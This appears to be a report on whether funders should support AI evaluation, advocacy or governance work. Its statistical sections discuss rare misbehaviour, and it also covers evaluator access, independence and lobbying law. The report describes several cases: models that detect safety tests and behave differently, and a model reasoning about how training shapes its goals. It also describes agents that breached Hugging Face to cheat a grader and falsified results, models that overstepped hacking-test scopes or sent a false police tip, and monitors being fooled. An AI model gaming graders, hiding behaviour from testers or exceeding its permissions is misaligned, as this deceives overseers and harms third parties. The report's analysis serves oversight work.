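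The two kinds of test also differ in which result is stronger evidence. A model that solves a hacking task can certainly hack, but one that fails may only have been poorly prompted. In a misbehaviour test, one confirmed bad act proves that the model sometimes acts badly. A single clean run proves very little, but a thousand prove more, and testers can calculate how much.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

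Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs, with no bad act | Highest rate still compatible with the result | Bad acts at that rate in ten million uses |
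|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 runs would pass a thousand-run test 99% of the time and still misbehave about 100 times in ten million uses. In its pilot report, Anthropic accepted that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off harmful actions, which are the hardest to detect in tests.

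The judge's mistakes raise the upper limit further. If the judge misses half of all bad acts, the limit after a thousand apparently clean runs is 0.6%.

Developers can measure much lower rates by monitoring real use. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, listing attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of responses and unauthorised data transfers in under 0.0002%. Testers would need about 30,000 test runs with no incidents to establish the first limit and 1.5 million to establish the second. But monitoring counts only the behaviour the monitor recognises.

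Testers can also make rare behaviour common enough to count by writing the start of a bad output for the model and seeing whether it continues the same way. In such tests, hugobowne reports, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of coding runs, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison helps show which model is safer, but neither range is an estimate of how often the models take such actions in normal use.

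A funder can buy more runs fairly easily. At a hypothetical price of $1 per run, a million-dollar grant pays for a million runs. If none of them shows misbehaviour, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate falls to three in a million. Doubling the number of runs, again with no misbehaviour, halves the limit.

But repeated runs of one scenario are rarely independent evidence about other scenarios. One set of Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5, covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to a passage from the company's report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. If the core scenario largely determines how a model behaves, a thousand runs of those variants are closer to three observations than to a thousand. Three observations without bad behaviour are compatible with bad behaviour in up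 to 63% of comparable scenarios. Money for a fourth, quite different scenario would therefore do more good than money for another thousand runs of the first three.

### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Before acting, many models now write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of the samples that Apollo Research examined in 2025. Haiku 4.5 showed so many clear signs of recognising the three scenarios above that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations and chose not to publish them in full. Its perfect blackmail score is therefore weak evidence, even by Anthropic's standards.

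In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on a measure of test awareness, the highest of any model tested by the research group Neo Research, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Three Chinese models scored between 17% and 60%, and the researchers attributed the lowest score to weaker reasoning. If they are right, test results will become less trustworthy as models improve. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from different measures, so they do not by themselves show a rising trend.

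A model's awareness that it is being evaluated matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is experimental evidence that it can. *When AIs Scheme*, by edmon02, summarises an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. The models schemed more when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated, and less when they added such thoughts.

The effect on the rare-event bound can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test runs and always behaves well in those. Of a thousand clean runs, only 200 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, or up to 150,000 bad acts in ten million uses where it suspects nothing. Testers cannot correct for this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise others without mentioning it.

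Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be scored. It describes a model that could correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the testers reward obedience to dangerous instructions. Some of the reasoning was so elaborate that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested.

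Anthropic and Apollo Research drew different conclusions about Opus 4.6. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Ivanov, quoting Anthropic's report on the model, says Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was aware of being tested. Anthropic found that suspicion of being watched had a "moderate effect" and generally made the model more compliant. Upstox reports that Anthropic still thought it was not missing important problems, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and observed the model in pilot use.

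Anthropic had more evidence than Apollo, but also a commercial reason to be satisfied with it. In August it discovered that, during a hacking test in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's own records therefore contained a serious incident that the company had not found when it released the model. The episode doesn't prove that the model hid bad intentions from its testers, because the model's instructions had described the setting as a simulation.

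### How recent problems came to light

Anthropic found the January incident by searching old transcripts. Several other discoveries in 2026 also came from sources other than misbehaviour test scores.

The closest thing to an exception is a finding about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Højmark and Newman (2026), two Apollo researchers, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. They call this update-aware reasoning. They noticed it in transcripts from standard behaviour tests, which did not mention training, and had not tried to provoke it.

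A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals, and pursue them after release. GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted, so the finding is evidence that it can and tends to reason this way, but not that it was plotting against them. OpenAI has since described the same kind of reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training. At other times, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

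A planned evaluation produced the GLM-5.3 transcripts, but the discovery depended on people reading them for things the test did not measure. The discovery also weakens the evidence from tests of finished models, since a model that had gamed its training could pass those tests. Højmark and Newman therefore want evaluators to study models throughout training.

The second case is less alarming but involved real people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and working around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

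Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Haiku 4.5, the model with the perfect blackmail score, used a police tip form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages at the time. Its instructions banned several kinds of action but not submitting forms, so the people who wrote them were partly at fault, although no one had told the model to pose as a witness.

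The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic, because their own system had marked it as spam. They criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to keep live internet access off in internal evaluations until its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The company evidently thought its monitoring could not yet do so.

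British testers were quicker to notice a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of an AI Security Institute hacking test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. The institute learned of this misbehaviour from a test meant to measure hacking skill, for which it had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access.

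### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was also testing hacking skill in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

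These agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly because of it. Knowing they were being tested had made other models more careful, but these agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that they tried to deceive the automated graders and that there was little evidence they tried to deceive human reviewers.

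Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It reported the attack to law enforcement and then disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged activity inside its own systems on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team at the company saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the people who led the response to a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

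The independent investigation explains a great deal about how the agents behaved but much less about why nobody stopped them. OpenAI set the period it covered, and Greenblatt notes in a summary that the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents" to read them. In over 7% of those transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results. The changes were small trials that were easy to notice, but a judge that relies on transcripts can't be more reliable than the transcripts themselves.

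After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three break-ins at outside organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the January incident with Opus 4.6 only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe.

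| Problem | What the model was doing | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's reasoning about training | Standard behaviour tests | Researchers reading transcripts |
| False police tip by Haiku 4.5 | Automated tasks on random webpages | Anthropic's own reporting, after two months |
| Mythos 5 exceeding its permitted scope | UK test of hacking skill | The institute's observation of its own test |
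| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI test of hacking skill | The victim, then a security alert at OpenAI |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | Tests of hacking skill | Searches of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |

### Room to improve or reason to doubt

An optimist can conclude from these cases that misbehaviour evaluation is the less saturated half of the field. Researchers keep finding important behaviour they had not looked for, and some improvements are obvious, such as more varied scenarios and tests during training. Existing tests have also been right about some things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's published model reports had already described the two alignment problems behind its break-ins.

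New tests can also lead to practical fixes. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. This result is a strong reason to use similar protections in internal research.

The pessimistic reading is that developers and governments are basing decisions on these tests that the tests cannot support. OpenAI attributed the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Testers would have had to anticipate that combination. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

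The 3/n rule also assumes independence, which did not hold in the breach. One agent set up the main message board, and hundreds then copied and extended what others had found. If one bad act can lead hundreds of agents to join in, multiplying a low rate of misbehaviour by the number of uses can badly underestimate the harm. A test that runs agents one at a time would not reveal this.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage to 9 July, the same week as the breach. Greenblatt estimates that this model accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the rest, and tests before public release would not necessarily cover such a model.

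A confirmed bad act is good enough evidence for a developer to retrain a model or restrict its access, but a clean result is much too weak to justify removing protections. Suppose, with invented figures, that each bad act costs $10,000 and that monitoring to prevent them costs $5 million for ten million uses. Monitoring is worth buying if it would prevent more than 500 bad acts, a rate of 0.005%. To rule out a rate that high, a developer would need 60,000 clean runs, all of them independent, realistic and unrecognised as tests. No published misbehaviour test comes close to meeting those conditions, so the developer should buy the monitoring whatever the test result.

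There is a serious case for funding monitoring with money that might otherwise go to new evaluation scenarios. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case on its list, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Developers are currently missing behaviour that agents have barely tried to hide. The list includes only incidents that someone discovered, however, so it may leave out the most skilful concealment.

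Scenario tests remain the better tool for behaviour that would be too harmful to discover in use, such as sabotage of safety research. A funder supporting them will probably do more good by paying for unfamiliar scenarios, people to read transcripts and studies of models in training than by paying for further runs of the blackmail test. But better detection would not have been enough at OpenAI, where staff saw part of the problem in May, yet the company kept running the tests. Outside evaluators could have warned of the problem then only if OpenAI had let them see its training runs.

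## Whether evaluation organisations lack money, people or access

An outside group that wants to study a model in training needs the developer's permission, researchers who can interpret what they see, and money to pay them. Donors can supply only the money. If the main obstacle is a lack of researchers or permission, a larger grant may do little more than raise salaries.

### Budgets and staff

The best public figures are for METR. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a nonprofit database, lists revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 and an operating budget of $8.2 million. The difference would fund about eight months of work at that rate. But nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year a donor promises it, so METR may already have plans for the money. Gyges reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR tells the press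 it has about 35 employees. METR's website lists 25 technical staff.

Epoch AI received at least $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The largest award, $22.7 million in October, is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient Giving announced in September. It is probably the first-year payment of that renewal, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

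There are no comparable public figures for Apollo Research or for the evaluation teams inside AI companies. The company teams could easily be larger than all the outside groups combined. Without their budgets, nobody can work out total spending on evaluation, which is the x in the earlier formula for marginal value.

Businesses have also entered the field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Donations are most likely to displace company spending when they fund work that companies already buy.

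### What more money would buy

Some people in the field think money no longer limits the leading evaluators. Others agree with Scott Alexander, who suggested in May 2026 that METR and Apollo Research could each use another $10 million well. That is more than METR's entire operating budget for 2025. Gyges notes that METR's recent funding already includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at RAND, a research institute.

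METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes during an earlier fundraising drive, called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the "central constraint" on its work. Fundraising limited hiring to some degree, because METR had to compete with rising pay at AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits donors' support and strong interest from candidates for several good hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes, so money had evidently helped to relieve the shortage of people.

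It may do so at a steep price, though. Suppose an evaluator pays 25 researchers $400,000 each and has to offer $600,000 to attract five more (these figures are invented). The new researchers cost $3 million. If the evaluator then raises everyone else's pay to match, it spends another $5 million, so each additional researcher costs $1.6 million. The raises may stop some of the original staff from leaving for an AI company, but the team has grown by only five. The evaluator could spend millions more and still be short of people, so Alexander and the people who think METR has enough money could both be right.

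One commenter replying to elizabethbarnes tentatively doubted that METR was the best choice for individual donors. METR had already won a large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which suggested it could raise money from outside the usual AI safety funders. Individuals can also give to advocacy groups that many foundations cannot support.

During its earlier fundraising drive, METR was open to donations from AI company employees, within limits, but it now says it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This excludes Anthropic's staff, whose shares account for part of the expected growth in philanthropy, so METR may benefit less from that growth than other groups.

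### Where new researchers go

Most evaluators recruit from a pool that includes alumni of fellowships, which are short programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni. Over 200 come from MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, and 11 come from the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The gap partly reflects the programmes' sizes and ages, and the dataset may cover some programmes better than others, but it is consistent with a common complaint that nearly all the entry routes into AI safety are for researchers.

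The dataset could eventually show how many alumni still work in AI safety after one, two or three years, and which fellowships send the most people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its creator listed both as open questions. The answers matter to donors who want to help outside evaluators, because a fellowship that mostly supplies AI companies would do little to relieve METR's shortage and might train its competitors' staff.

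Experts have given technical newcomers some reason to choose evaluation. In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (O'Brien et al., 2025), 53 specialists rated 105 research areas. Evaluation topics were among the highest rated, including tests of whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons and tests for deception and scheming. The ratings combined importance and tractability, so they are evidence about k, the productivity of the work. They don't show how much money or talent each topic already had, and funding has grown a great deal since.

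### Why a typical project may add little

Building an evaluation is scientific research, and research projects vary enormously in value. A useful evaluation rigorously measures an ability that people worry about, stays informative as models improve, and gives someone a reason to act. Evaluations are easy to start building, so the field attracts many projects that do none of these things well.

Suppose that the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that the typical (median) project is worth 1 unit. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution, because a few extreme cases account for much of the total:

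| Projects | Value |
|---|---|
| Median project | 1 unit |
| Mean of all projects | 7.4 units |
| Project at the threshold of the top 1% | 105 units |
| Share of all value from the best tenth | 76% |
| Share of all value from the worse half | 2% |

A typical newcomer adds 1 unit here, which supports the view that more people would help little. But a funder who backs a hundred newcomers without being able to tell them apart gets an average of 7.4 units from each, because a few do outstanding work. Such uneven results are a reason to choose projects carefully, but a reason to fund fewer only if the average project achieves less than the money could elsewhere.

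The case for fewer projects is stronger if developers use only the best test of each kind. If the share of projects that exceed a given quality is inversely proportional to the square of that quality, the expected quality of the best test grows roughly with the square root of the number of projects. Doubling the number of projects would then raise it by about 41%.

Nobody has measured how widely the value of evaluations varies, and the standard deviation of 2 is only an illustration. Governance projects may vary just as much, so a donor can't use this argument alone to choose governance over evaluation.

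### What AI labour changes

AI agents can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

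In each case, someone had already decided what counted as failure and how to measure it. Evaluators often have to decide this themselves, and METR's trial of model-designed evaluations suggests that models are still poor at it.

Models are also poor judges of other people's ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models to choose between the safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% range for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done barely better than chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The experts' labels could be wrong about which proposals would prove valuable, but funders have little better evidence to use.

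Poor judgement loses a lot of value when proposals differ widely in worth. If one proposal is worth 10 units and the other is worth 1, choosing by coin toss yields 5.5 units on average. A model that is right 60% of the time yields 6.4, and a human judge who is right 77% of the time yields 7.9. The human judge's gain over the coin toss is therefore more than two and a half times the model's.

Automation should make newcomers less valuable if their main skill is turning someone else's idea into a working benchmark, and make people who choose good questions more valuable, because each can direct many agents. Spending on evaluation would also shift from salaries towards computing. Epoch AI reports that Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for its compute budget in July 2026. METR gets many of its tokens (the units in which AI companies sell model use) free from the companies whose models it tests.

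### Access inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A company may also be using a dangerous model internally before outside evaluators receive it, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

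METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, showed what evaluators can learn with wider access. It drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

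For the same project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. According to METR, this depth of access let it put an upper bound on the risk without caveats that its earlier work had needed, which several more benchmarks run from outside would not have achieved.

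#### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

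In the first major report after the announcement, METR disclosed that Anthropic's redactions covered a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had been studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

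A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give it to the committee either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason for secrecy is serious, because publishing the details could speed up the race that worries METR. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR calls highly uncertain.

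#### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised similar employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
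|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
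| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act when nobody was forcing it to. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access.

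The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms, because an internal-only model was behind most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

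The agreements protect the assessors' right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers will therefore be able to see that something is missing and how much the assessor thinks it matters.

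#### How access affects the need for money

METR's study of Anthropic's research took about half a person-year. At an invented cost of $400,000 per person-year, that is roughly $210,000, which METR could easily afford. More money would not have restored the redacted evidence. People at METR have previously said that companies' willingness to share access is a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity, and this case fits that.

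But staff could soon become a tighter limit than access. A team of six is equal to nearly a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. If five developers each admitted a team that size, METR would need 30 people, more than its entire listed technical staff, and would have nobody left to develop new tests. Hiring and training them would take longer than signing the access agreements, so a donor who expects access to widen has a reason to fund recruitment beforehand.

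### The dispute over independence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR far too small to check Anthropic, which has nearly 900 employees for each member of the METR team there.

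METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

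METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at many millions of dollars. Gyges also suspects that Coefficient Giving expected its money for RAND to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

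AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to testing their models. This explains why the ties exist, but an official who distrusts the companies may still discount the findings. METR's funding is also broader than the criticism suggests. No single source provided as much as half of its 2025 revenue, and its donors include the Pew and Packard foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute.

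METR's conduct is the best evidence in its favour. It reported that its researcher had got past Anthropic's monitors, and it told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from its later report. An evaluator eager to please would probably have been vaguer about both. But outsiders can't see which questions METR chose not to ask, so its record is not a full answer to the charge.

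Independence matters more because evaluators have no settled methods to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. In financial auditing, detailed standards limit how far an auditor's sympathies can affect the result. An evaluator of loss-of-control risk has to rely much more on judgement. For that reason Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wants the underlying evidence to be public.

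### Whether outside money is worth more

A dollar from a funder without ties to AI companies could be worth more than one from a funder with them, if it makes officials more willing to believe the evaluator's findings. As an invented example, suppose 40% of officials would act on a warning from an evaluator that depends on AI wealth, and 60% would act on the same warning from one that doesn't. The second evaluator's work would then be worth 1.5 times as much.

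A single grant brings little of that premium if the rest of the budget stays the same. An official who distrusts METR because it accepts free tokens won't change their mind when a foundation pays for another researcher. The premium is largest when new money replaces a tie to an AI company, for example by paying for tokens that the company now gives away. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, so it would have little reason to object.

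Donors can do less about the other ties. They can pay for a long break between a researcher's job at an AI company and any assessment of that company, but this shrinks an already small pool of experts. They can also pay to train evaluators who have never worked at an AI company, but those evaluators would have less experience. Grants also cannot guarantee that a company will keep admitting evaluators whose findings it dislikes, because that would require a law.

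## Which parts of governance work are short of resources

A law giving outside evaluators a right of access to AI companies would take four kinds of work:

- Governance researchers would study how much access evaluators need and which companies the law should cover.
- Lawyers and technical specialists would draft the bill and, after it passed, write the standards and procedures for applying it. This is drafting and implementation.
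- Advocates would persuade legislators to vote for it.
- A public body with enough state capacity would enforce it.

Each kind of governance work has different funders, so one can be short of money while another has plenty. Most of the evidence people offer for a shortage concerns advocacy in the United States.

### Researchers and advocates

In 2025 Michael Dickens reviewed neglected AI projects for Rethink Priorities, a research group, and recommended advocacy over both technical and policy research, mainly because advocacy had less money. In the report's summary, Rethink Priorities put funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for all research. Implementation covers both drafting and advocacy, including writing bills, briefing policymakers and communicating with the public.

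Dickens made a rough estimate by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to tally the two fields. It found about twice as many researchers as policy people, with twice the budget. The tool made some counting errors. Most of what it classed as AI policy had nothing to do with existential risk or was policy research, and it left out independent alignment researchers. Dickens therefore thought the true ratio of research to policy was higher than two to one.

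Dickens also cited Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there were three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Green-Lowe had counted about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in US AI policy, mostly from job titles on public websites. He did not publish the list of names, and he had a stake in the result because he ran an advocacy group that was losing its funding and later closed.

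Together, the two ratios roughly reproduce the 10% figure. If there are 200 technical researchers and 100 policy people, and three policy people do research for every one who does advocacy, there are 275 researchers and 25 advocates. Advocacy is then about 9% the size of research. This is only weak support for the 10% figure, because both ratios are rough and the 10% figure measures money, not headcount.

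At an assumed $250,000 per person, Green-Lowe's count gives a crude estimate that US governance research cost about $50 million a year and advocacy about $14 million.

There is good reason to suspect that there are too few advocates, although a ratio of three to one doesn't prove it. Any number of advocates can use the same report, whereas every meeting with a legislator takes up an advocate's time. Dickens adds that policy researchers already have some idea of how to write safety rules, and that a slow research programme may finish too late if AI advances quickly. Some questions still need researchers. Dickens wanted more work on how governments would enforce a pause in AI development, which advocates for a pause would have to explain.

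### Three policy grants, or at least eight

The 2026 forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* reports that, of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's fund for transformative AI listed for 2025, three were for policy work. They went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, which received its grant for a policy fellowship.

A commenter replied that the count had missed several policy grants of over $1 million each. The commenter named the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and thought there might be others. The writer agreed that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method, and said the main aim had been to find grants to lobbying groups.

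With those five added, at least eight of the 158 grants were for policy, or 5% instead of 2%. The writer also noted that the fund calls the grants on its page "featured", so the list may be incomplete. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of spending, since it counts a $50,000 grant the same as a $5 million one.

Five of the eight recipients mainly do research. Of the others, Global Shield does advocacy, Tarbell supports journalism and Training for Good trains people. The correction therefore weakens the claim that Coefficient Giving neglects governance as a whole, but does much less to rebut the claim that it neglects advocacy.

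The writer found one large grant to a lobbying group, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024, but there may have been others. Impala lists $16.8 million for that group from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which would make Coefficient Giving and its associated funders a major source of money for lobbying. But the same entry gives the group's 2024 revenue as only $501,700, so the two figures must cover different periods or organisations, or one is wrong.

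### Why the tax status of a group matters

Under US tax law, donors to a 501(c)(3) organisation, or charity, can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the organisation may do only limited lobbying and must not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit and do some electoral work, provided social welfare remains its main purpose, but gifts to it are not deductible.

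A private foundation can give to a 501(c)(4), but only for nonpartisan work, and it must follow a special procedure for supervising the grant. Many foundations avoid this procedure by funding only charities. Most donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have already committed to charity, cannot support much 501(c)(4) work. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens explains that most of his charitable money was in such a fund and could not go to political groups. Coefficient Giving has more legal freedom, but according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, it worries that politically charged grants could damage its reputation.

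Charities can do more lobbying than many donors realise. Most can choose a rule that lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million could put $400,000 into lobbying, more than the $310,000 given for the largest safety lobbying group in the forum post. PauseAI US, a charity that organises protests for a pause, has hired a full-time lobbyist.

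One commenter on the post argued that tax status was a smaller obstacle than the writer believed. Charities that do advocacy, including Palisade Research and PauseAI, were also short of money, because most big funders dislike advocacy about existential risk. If the commenter is right, donors can still help relieve the shortage by giving to these charities from a donor-advised fund.

#### The cost of losing the deduction

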